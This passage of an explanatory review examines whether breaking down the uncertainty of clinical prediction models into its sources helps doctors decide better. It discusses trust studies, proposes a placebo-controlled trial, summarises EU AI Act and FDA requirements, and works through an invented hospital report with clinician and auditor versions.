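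The man's other figures show that a feature's contribution to uncertainty does not always indicate what to measure next. The second-largest contribution shown, 0.24, came from his sex, which there is no reason to measure in more detail. His body mass index contributed 0.00, but at 17.7 it is below 18.5, the usual lower limit for a healthy weight. A doctor might well ask whether he had recently lost weight, which can be a sign of cancer, but would miss that question by considering only the features with high scores.

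egRUE is even less suited to inputs that are missing altogether. It needs a value to reconstruct, and if the software fills the gap with an average, the decoder will probably reconstruct that average well. The missing test would then get a low score because it is missing.

The man's answer could not have changed this prediction, because the model has no input for how much a person smokes. To find out whether it should have one, the developers would need to record the amount for a sample of people, retrain the model with it and compare its NLL with the current model's on new cases. If the NLL improved, they would still have to check whether the answer moves enough people across the follow-up scan threshold to justify asking everyone.

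## Trust: whether people judge predictions better when told the source of doubt

Often a doctor has no further test to order, or no time for one, and must decide how much to rely on a prediction. The third premise is that doctors decide this better when they know which inputs make the prediction uncertain. Many clinicians want to know more about a model's uncertainty, but there is much less evidence that knowing its source improves their judgement.

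### More trust and calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 yes/no predictions, 80 of them right, and a doctor either follows each prediction or does the opposite. The table shows what might happen when the doctor sees only the prediction, and when the doctor sees it in each of two displays that add information.

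| Display | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 |
| Display A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Display B | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

Display A only increases trust. The doctor now follows 90% of the predictions, whether they are right or wrong. The doctor still makes more correct decisions, because the model is usually right, but also follows six more wrong predictions. The harm from those six outweighs the benefit if each one sends home a patient with sepsis. Display B improves calibration, because the doctor follows more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. To tell the two displays apart, a study has to measure separately how often the doctor follows right predictions and how often the doctor follows wrong ones.

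Many studies measure only whether trust rises. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. Participants reported that all three increased their trust, and feature attributions had the most significant effects. But the model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether an explanation would lower trust in a prediction that deserved less.

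### What clinicians ask for

The best-known evidence that clinicians care about the source of uncertainty is an interview study, *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed a convenience sample of five cardiac critical care clinicians at one children's hospital about a model, not yet in clinical use, that estimates the chance of cardiac arrest in the next 10 minutes from vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

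The five clinicians looked at three hand-drawn sketches of the risk over time. The first was a plain baseline that showed the score and its error. The second used shape to draw attention to low uncertainty, and the third used colour to draw attention to high uncertainty. All five initially preferred the first. But when they discussed how it might affect treatment, they mostly talked about the score alone, while the second sketch led all of them to discuss how the score related to its uncertainty. They distrusted the third because its colour changes reminded them of a faulty monitor.

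Harrigan and colleagues conclude that trust may depend most on how transparent the sources of uncertainty are, rather than on the amount of uncertainty. All five clinicians wanted to know which raw data had changed the risk and its uncertainty, and all mentioned gaps in the data, such as those left when a sensor lead falls off. The three sketches varied only in how they showed the amount of uncertainty, so the conclusion is based on what the clinicians said they wanted, not on their reactions to a display of sources. The clinicians also said they would check a patient whose risk was rising, however uncertain the score was, so it is unclear what knowing the source would change.

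Studies of larger groups have found much the same. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 23 healthcare professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know its uncertainty. Uncertainty drew strong agreement from more people than any other item, but the difference between uncertainty and features was not statistically significant. The survey asked about the two separately, so it doesn't show how many people would want to know which features contribute to the uncertainty.

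Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians, who also asked for both. They saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A display could serve that purpose well without improving the decisions.

*The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues), a study of 131 medical students from Singapore and China, found that explanations and uncertainty estimates made AI more usable, but that the explanations needed to be more clinically relevant. This is again evidence about perceptions. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes traffic-light labels for uncertainty to improve clinicians' trust, but illustrates them with example patients instead of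 testing them on users.

### Decisions with a total uncertainty figure

An attribution has to help people more than a single uncertainty figure does. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested such a figure in two online experiments. In the first, 445 participants each made 40 yes/no judgements about people in public datasets, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and its uncertainty. All participants learned after each answer whether it was correct.

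Seeing the prediction greatly improved participants' accuracy. Adding the uncertainty improved it slightly more (p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05). It also made participants' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the gain probably didn't come from taking longer.

Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction. The other 141 who saw the uncertainty would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Some of the gain may therefore have come from following the model more often, as with display A, although the improvement in confidence suggests that calibration improved too. Unlike a doctor who can examine the patient, the participants had no information that the model lacked, so they were less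 able to correct a wrong prediction.

The uncertainty figures were also unusually good. Marusich and colleagues ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and used the spread of its probabilities as the uncertainty. They then used the correct answers to check that the figures distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. A hospital can't make that check for a new patient. The researchers acknowledge that lower-quality figures might not help.

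The second experiment, with 600 participants, compared a single uncertainty number with a full distribution, each drawn in two ways. Neither the extra detail nor the type of chart significantly affected accuracy. An attribution is a different kind of detail, but the result is a reason not to assume that more information about uncertainty leads to better decisions.

People can also misread the total uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with expert users, many participants judged the size of the uncertainty by the peak or trough of an interval instead of its width. Adding the uncertainty display significantly lowered participants' confidence in their decisions. That drop is an improvement only if it is larger for bad decisions than for good ones.

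### Decisions with an explanation of the uncertainty

*Getting a CLUE* (2020), which introduced the CLUE method described earlier, includes an experiment with a control group. Forty machine learning graduate students, ten in each of four groups, answered 18 questions about law students and criminal defendants. Each question showed one case with high uncertainty and one with low, and asked whether the model would be certain about a third.

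Each group saw a low-uncertainty case obtained in a different way. For the first group, CLUE generated it by changing the uncertain case until the uncertainty fell. The second group saw a real case that other people had chosen as similar, and the third saw a real case chosen at random. For the fourth, the researchers changed the inputs in the direction of the uncertainty's slope. The CLUE group answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for each group shown a real case and 53% for the fourth group.

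The group shown random cases had just as much to look at as the CLUE group, so CLUE's lead of 20 percentage points came from the content of its examples. The slope method's low score suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than a random one. But participants predicted the model's uncertainty, not whether its predictions were right, so someone could become very good at the task without knowing when to override the model. Helping people anticipate uncertainty is also different from finding its true source, and CLUE did no better than chance at finding the source in the test by Iversen and colleagues.

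*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, which evaluates the reconstruction-based method egRUE, comes closer to the third premise. Five medical experts each answered nine questions about images of blood cells. They saw an image, the model's classification and an uncertainty score, and rated how far they agreed with the classification. They then saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the image that contributed to the uncertainty, and reported whether it had increased, decreased or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

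There were three questions in each of three categories:

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Change in confidence after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | Tended to rise, as it should |
| Wrong | High | Tended to fall, as it should |
| Wrong | Low | Mixed, with four increases among 15 responses |

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. But half of the 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty scores. If most of the 12 agreements were among these, the experts were using the scores sensibly, but the scores were misleading. No group worked without the scores, so the study can't show whether they reduced agreement with wrong predictions.

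The changes in confidence are hard to interpret because the explanation always came second, and a second look at the same cell might have changed some experts' minds without it. The experts also reported the change themselves, in answer to a question that invited them to say the explanation had influenced them. They didn't rate their agreement with the classification again, so their agreement before and after the explanation can't be compared.

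The choice of categories creates a further problem. An expert could ignore the content of every explanation and treat it as extra emphasis on the score, becoming more confident after a low score and less confident after a high one. This expert's confidence would move the right way in the first two categories and the wrong way in the third, and the actual results partly fit that pattern. The study didn't include a fourth category, right predictions with high uncertainty, which would have exposed the problem because the same expert would have lost confidence in correct predictions.

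The paper claims that egRUE's explanations improve calibrated trust. Its study had five participants and no control group, so the results justify a larger trial but provide little evidence for the claim.

### When a reason for doubt reassures

The third category is the most dangerous because the low score gives an expert no warning that the prediction is wrong. In all four cases where confidence rose, the experts said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. This supports a serious objection to uncertainty attribution, which is that a plausible reason for doubt can make a model look competent, and the user may then trust its answer more.

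Harrigan and colleagues suggest that clinicians trust a model that is uncertain when they are. Such a match should raise confidence only if it occurs less often when the model is wrong than when it is right. Suppose 80% of predictions are right, and the explanation matches the doctor's own doubts for 60% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. After a match, the chance that the prediction is right is still 80%. If the explanation matched for only 30% of the wrong predictions, a match would raise the chance to 89%. The egRUE study doesn't report how often the explanations matched, so it doesn't show that the four increases were justified.

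Experiments show that explanations of predictions can mislead people. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which correct AI explanations did not improve students' diagnoses, but plausible, misleading ones made them significantly worse than a control group's. The students who saw misleading explanations tended to be confident whether or not they were right. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness* (2023), a case study on rectal cancer, warns that superficially convincing explanations could lead physicians to rely on uncertain predictions.

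Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with the public in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same starting level, the explanations helped on average only if the AI was right more than 62% of the time.

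One reply to the objection is that experience offers some protection. Xu and colleagues found that experienced primary care physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. But the four increases in the egRUE study came from medical experts, so experience may not be enough.

The design of the display can reduce the risk. Xu and colleagues also found that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, so software could ask for the doctor's own judgement before showing the prediction. It could also explain the uncertainty only when the total is high, since a reason for doubt is least useful when the model reports almost none. In the egRUE study, this second change would have removed the explanations that led to the four increases, but the experts would still have seen a wrong prediction with a reassuring score.

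Explaining uncertainty may also affect people differently from explaining a prediction, because it gives them reasons to hesitate over a diagnosis, for example, rather than accept it. No experiment described here compares the two directly.

### What an extra display costs

Doctors also have limited time to read a breakdown of the uncertainty. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed worried about alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many. Some suggested showing results only when the model is very certain.

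Wysocki and colleagues measured how explanations affected decisions and the time taken to make them. Their 23 participants used a tool called CORONET to decide whether to admit ten fictional patients to hospital. For the first five patients, they saw a recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw an explanation of the prediction, but not of its uncertainty. It showed how the patient compared with earlier ones and how much each feature contributed to the score.

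When participants agreed with the tool, their median decision time fell from 48 to 38 seconds with the explanation. When they disagreed, it rose from 61 to 84 seconds, though not statistically significantly. The researchers see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreements, because people may use an explanation to support what they already believe. They think the slower disagreements could be beneficial, since people may be thinking harder. The explanations always came in the second half, so practice may account for some of the faster decisions.

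The extra attention an explanation takes could therefore be worthwhile when the model is wrong. The tool was set up to be wrong about one patient in each half, recommending discharge for someone who needed admission. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. This suggests that explanations help, but the difference is only four people and the two patients were not the same.

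Both of these patients needed admission because of complications or risks linked to recent chemotherapy, but CORONET uses only features related to the severity of COVID-19. This also limits uncertainty attribution, which can divide uncertainty only among a model's inputs. A doctor who saw most of the uncertainty assigned to a blood test might look more closely at that test and still overlook the chemotherapy.

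### A trial that could settle the question

A trial would need four groups of clinicians, all working through the same patient records. The first group would see only the prediction, and the second would also see the total uncertainty. The third would see both, plus a correct attribution of the uncertainty. The fourth would see both, plus a shuffled attribution as a placebo, which would look equally credible but identify the wrong source.

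| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty against prediction alone | The effect of knowing how uncertain a prediction is |
| Shuffled attribution against total uncertainty | The effect of having any explanation, including false reassurance and distraction |
| Correct attribution against shuffled attribution | The effect of knowing the right source |
| Correct attribution against total uncertainty | What a hospital would gain by adding the display |

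The researchers could create a known source of uncertainty by hiding two results, such as albumin and lactate, in complete records where one affects the prediction much more than the other. If albumin accounted for 80% of the uncertainty from the missing results and lactate for 20%, the placebo would swap the two figures. Clinicians couldn't easily dismiss the placebo, because both results would be missing. To test uncertainty from unfamiliarity, the researchers could leave a type of patient out of the training data, as Bley and colleagues left out photographs of people in hats.

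Each clinician would estimate the patient's risk before and after seeing the prediction. They would then choose to treat, not to treat or to request one of the hidden results, which would arrive after a delay. The main outcomes would be how often clinicians followed correct predictions and how often they followed incorrect ones. The researchers could also score the risk estimates against what happened to the patients, record the time taken and ask about trust. Comparing the answers about trust with the decisions would show whether reported trust is a useful measure.

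Using old records would keep patients out of danger. The records should include right and wrong predictions, each with both high and low uncertainty. Each clinician should see only one kind of attribution, because someone who saw both might work out which was false. Clinicians would have to agree beforehand to take part knowing that the display might mislead them, and learn afterwards which kind they had seen.

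Such a trial would have to be much larger than the egRUE study. Suppose clinicians follow 40% of wrong predictions with the shuffled attribution, as in the 12 of 30 responses, and 30% with the correct one. Each group would need about 350 independent responses to wrong predictions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If each clinician saw ten wrong predictions, and responses from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 670 responses from 68 clinicians, or about 270 clinicians in total. Each clinician would also see 30 right predictions and, at roughly 50 seconds per record, would need a little over half an hour.

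The placebo could also keep a hospital from paying for an attribution system it doesn't need. If correct and shuffled attributions improved decisions by about the same amount, the benefit would come from making clinicians stop and think, not from telling them the source of the uncertainty. The hospital could then try a short pause before each decision, which would cost far less and wouldn't lead anyone to order the wrong test.

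## What to report at deployment, and what rules ask for

A rule can require developers to report how accurate a model is overall, how uncertain each prediction is, or which inputs make a prediction uncertain. The EU AI Act's articles on transparency, human oversight and accuracy require developers to report overall accuracy but don't mention the other two. In the United States, the FDA's guidance on clinical software recommends pointing out missing or unexpected inputs, but doesn't recommend estimating how much uncertainty they cause.

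### The EU's AI Act

The relevant duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI in many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, the metrics behind it and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy.

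Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output correctly and decide in a particular case to disregard it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

None of the three articles contains the word "uncertainty". A regulator could argue that nobody can sensibly decide when to disregard a prediction without knowing how uncertain it is. But the Act does not specify the means, and a developer could reply that training and clear instructions are enough.

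Two duties in Article 13 could still affect uncertainty attribution. Where applicable, the instructions must describe a system's ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", so a developer who chose to include an attribution would probably have to describe it. And if an audit found that predictions were much less accurate when albumin was missing, the instructions would have to include this as a known circumstance affecting accuracy.

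None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later date applies to medical devices (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026).

The requirements may become more specific before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the dates, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that developers will use to comply. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage new ways of measuring accuracy, in cooperation with metrology authorities, whose uncertainty budgets already list each source of uncertainty. Medical device law may become the primary framework for medical devices, under a Commission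 proposal described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

### The FDA's guidance and a medical recommendation

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance that it reissued in January 2026. The fourth is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying primarily on the software. To meet it, the FDA recommends showing what is unknown about the patient, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

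One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected input was missing. Another uses the daily step counts of patients with chronic lung disease. It reports how many days have no data and whether the counts vary a lot from day to day. This is close to an uncertainty attribution because it identifies an input and a reason to doubt it, but it doesn't estimate the effect on the result. RUNE's results showed that this effect can differ enormously between patients, while an "albumin missing" flag would look the same for all of them.

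In the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, and so is software that detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. A detailed breakdown of uncertainty is least likely to help when decisions are urgent.

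The clearest request to report the uncertainty of each prediction comes from researchers. Riley and colleagues recommend that clinical prediction models indicate it, and they compare two tools for traumatic brain injury. CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT gives its risk estimates without an interval. The CRASH interval reflects the limited data behind the model, so it measures only epistemic uncertainty.

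### A report for an imagined hospital

A hospital can report more than the rules require. All the figures in this example are invented. A model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital after major surgery. It is an ensemble of five networks that each output a prediction and a noise variance. The inputs form three clusters: vital signs, laboratory results and history.

One patient has a predicted stay of 12 days with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 days). The patient's albumin result is missing. The model would predict 9 days with a normal result and 15 with a low one, and the two are equally likely, so the missing result contributes a variance of 3² = 9. The patient has also had an organ transplant, which was rare in the training data, and the five networks give different estimates of its effect. The average patient's noise variance is 9, and the table divides the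 remaining 16 of this patient's variance among the clusters.

| Source of variance (squared days) | Vital signs | Laboratory results | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing results | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Noise above average | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Disagreement between networks | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The developers trained the model on the hospital's own measurements, so the noise variance already includes ordinary measurement error and the table has no row for it.

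These figures mean little without the following information:

| Item | The hospital's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Meaning of each figure | Missing results, noise above average or disagreement |
| Quantity and unit | Variance in squared days; the parts and the average noise add up to the total |
| Clusters | A full list of the inputs in each; two surgeons and a statistician chose them before seeing any attributions |
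| Baseline | 2,000 recent surgical patients at this hospital; values for absent inputs come from similar patients |
| Repeatability | In ten retrained ensembles, this patient's disagreement figure for history ranged from 2 to 7 |
| Disturbance test | Results from hiding known values and from entering unusual ones |
| Action | A threshold and a responsible person for each finding |

A report should first explain what each figure means, because the figures call for different responses. The 9 for laboratory results is a reason to consider a blood test. The 4 for history is a reason to collect data from more transplant patients, while the 2 for history is only a reason for caution. A single figure of 6 for history would hide this difference.

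The report should give amounts as well as percentages. The missing albumin result accounts for 36% of this patient's variance, or 3 days as a standard deviation. For a patient with a total variance of 1 squared day, the same 36% would be only 0.6 days, too little to matter. Most readers will also find days easier to understand than squared days.

An auditor needs the full list of inputs in each cluster because some inputs could belong to more than one. Oxygen saturation, for instance, is a vital sign when it comes from a pulse oximeter and a laboratory result when it comes from a blood sample. Moving it from one cluster to the other changes the figures for both. Whoever chooses the clusters should do so before seeing any results, because they could otherwise group the inputs to make an embarrassing source of uncertainty look small.

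The noise figures depend on the baseline patients and on how the software fills in absent inputs, so the report has to state both.

Repeatability measures how much a figure depends on the particular training run. If the figure for history ranges from 2 to 7 across runs and another cluster's ranges from 3 to 5, the report should call them tied. A hospital that buys its model usually can't retrain it, so it should require the supplier to provide these ranges.

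### Testing the figures

The figure for a missing result is the easiest to test. The developers can take patients whose albumin result is on file, hide it, record the predicted stay and the stated variance, then reveal the result. For patients like the one in the example, the prediction should rise or fall by 3 days, so the average squared change should be about 9. An average of 2 would mean that the software greatly overstates what the test would contribute. The developers can run this check without knowing how long the patients stayed. But as in the SepsisLab experiments, the patients with results on file may not be typical.

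That check shows whether the software correctly predicts changes in the model's own estimate. To test whether that estimate is accurate, the developers must compare the predictions made before and after revealing the albumin result with the actual stays. If the average squared error doesn't fall, the result isn't improving the predictions, however much it changes them.

For disagreement, the developers can replace one cluster's values with unusual but possible ones and count how often that cluster's figure rises the most. With three clusters, a method that chose at random would be right a third of the time. The test should include high and low values and mild and extreme changes, because a method can detect one kind of change and miss another.

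Noise figures need a different check because disturbing an input doesn't change how predictable the patient is. The developers can select the patients for whom history adds the most noise and compare the model's average squared error for them with its average stated variance. If the stated variance averages 20 but the squared error averages 10, the noise figures for these patients are probably too high.

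### The version for a clinician

A clinician needs to know what to do about one patient. The display could be this short:

> The expected stay is 12 days, with a 90% range of 4 to 20 days. The albumin result is missing. The estimate would be 9 days with a normal result and 15 days with a low one. Few earlier patients had a transplant, so the estimate is less reliable.

The display leaves out the variances. It also leaves out vital signs, because their contribution of 1 requires no action. It names albumin rather than "laboratory results" so that the surgeon knows which test to order. The FDA similarly recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first and making further detail available, to avoid information overload.

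As with the sepsis tests, the software should suggest the albumin test only if the result could change a decision. The result could do so if, for instance, the hospital reserves a rehabilitation place for anyone predicted to stay at least 14 days. Riley and colleagues propose a related check for risk estimates, based on how much of the uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60% lies below it and 40% above, more information may be worthwhile.

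The display also shouldn't overstate how much a missing result would narrow the predicted range. The albumin result would reduce the variance from 25 to 16, but the 90% range would only narrow from about 16 days to about 13.

### The version for an auditor

An auditor needs to find problems that affect many patients. The next table covers 2,000 patients who have already gone home, so their actual stays are known. Its figures are also invented, and the variances are in squared days.

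| Finding | Vital signs | Laboratory results | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a missing value | 4% | 38% | 2% |
| Average variance from missing values | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Average size of the noise figure, ignoring its sign | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Average disagreement | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Disturbance tests in which this cluster's disagreement rose most | 70% | 82% | 45% |

The noise figures are differences from the average patient, so positive and negative ones would cancel out if the auditor averaged them. Averaging their absolute values shows how much each cluster's noise varies between patients.

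Adding the average noise of 9 to the figures for missing values and disagreement gives an average stated variance of 14.6. If the average squared error is about 15, this variance is roughly right for the group as a whole. If it is 25, the model is overconfident, and the auditor should deal with that before looking at the breakdown.

The most useful finding is that 38% of patients lack a laboratory result and that these gaps add an average variance of 3.0. The hospital could find out why the results are missing and perhaps order the tests at admission. History causes the most disagreement, which suggests collecting more data on patients with rare conditions. But history passed only 45% of its disturbance tests, not far above the 33% expected by chance, so the developers should improve the method before the hospital relies on this finding to pay for new data.

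Averages may also fail to show high figures in small groups. If the disagreement is 40 for the 1% of patients who have had a transplant and zero for everyone else, it adds only 0.4 to the average, so the auditor should see the highest figures too. Riley and colleagues make the same point about fairness, noting that predictions are more uncertain for people whom the training data represent poorly and that single risk estimates don't show this.

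The auditor's version also needs a table of the average error for each patient group, because attributions can miss a constant bias like the pulse oximeter's. Article 13 already requires developers to report performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

### How this compares with a checklist for attributions

The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey is for studies that use feature attributions. They organise these methods around five choices that researchers should state:

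- what it means for an input to be absent
- the reference case
- the path from the reference to the actual case
- how the method alters cases to see what changes
- the rule for passing a quantity back through a network

The choices that matter depend on the method. Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, while the hospital's noise figures depend on what it means for a feature to be absent and which patients serve as the reference.

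The hospital's baseline entry covers the first two choices, and its report should add any others that its methods use. Another researcher can then use these choices to reproduce the calculation. A deployed system also needs the hospital's other entries, because the choices don't determine whether a figure describes noise or disagreement, or what a surgeon should do about it.

### Costs

Computation is a small part of the work when there are few clusters. Three clusters have eight combinations. The software can calculate the average for the empty combination once and reuse it, and the full combination needs no averaging. If the software averages each of the other six over 200 reference patients, the noise figures for one patient take about 6,000 network runs (six combinations × 200 patients × five networks), which is quick for small networks. The repeatability check takes more computation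 because retraining ten ensembles means training 50 networks.

Validation takes more of people's time, because someone has to design the disturbances, check that the altered records are medically possible and repeat the tests whenever the developers update the model. A hospital that can't do all of this should start with the figures for missing results, which it can test on its own records and which point to a specific action.

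Alert fatigue depends mostly on when the software interrupts. With the invented figures, a prompt for every missing laboratory result would appear for 380 of every 1,000 patients. If only a quarter of those results could change a decision, limiting prompts to them would reduce this to 95. The hospital should also count how many prompts lead to a test and how many tests change what the staff do. If almost none of the tests do, it should switch the prompts off.

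The least visible drawback of such a report is false assurance. A hospital could fill in every entry correctly and still have a poor system, since "45%" is a complete answer to the question about disturbance tests even if it is a poor result. To prevent this, the hospital should set pass marks before the tests and remove from the clinicians' display any figure that fails. It should also list important factors that the model doesn't use, such as recent chemotherapy, which CORONET left out.

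Auditors can't rely entirely on a supplier's own attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite research showing that someone can manipulate a system to produce almost any attribution while barely changing its predictions. An auditor should therefore choose some of the test patients and disturbances independently, without telling the supplier in advance.
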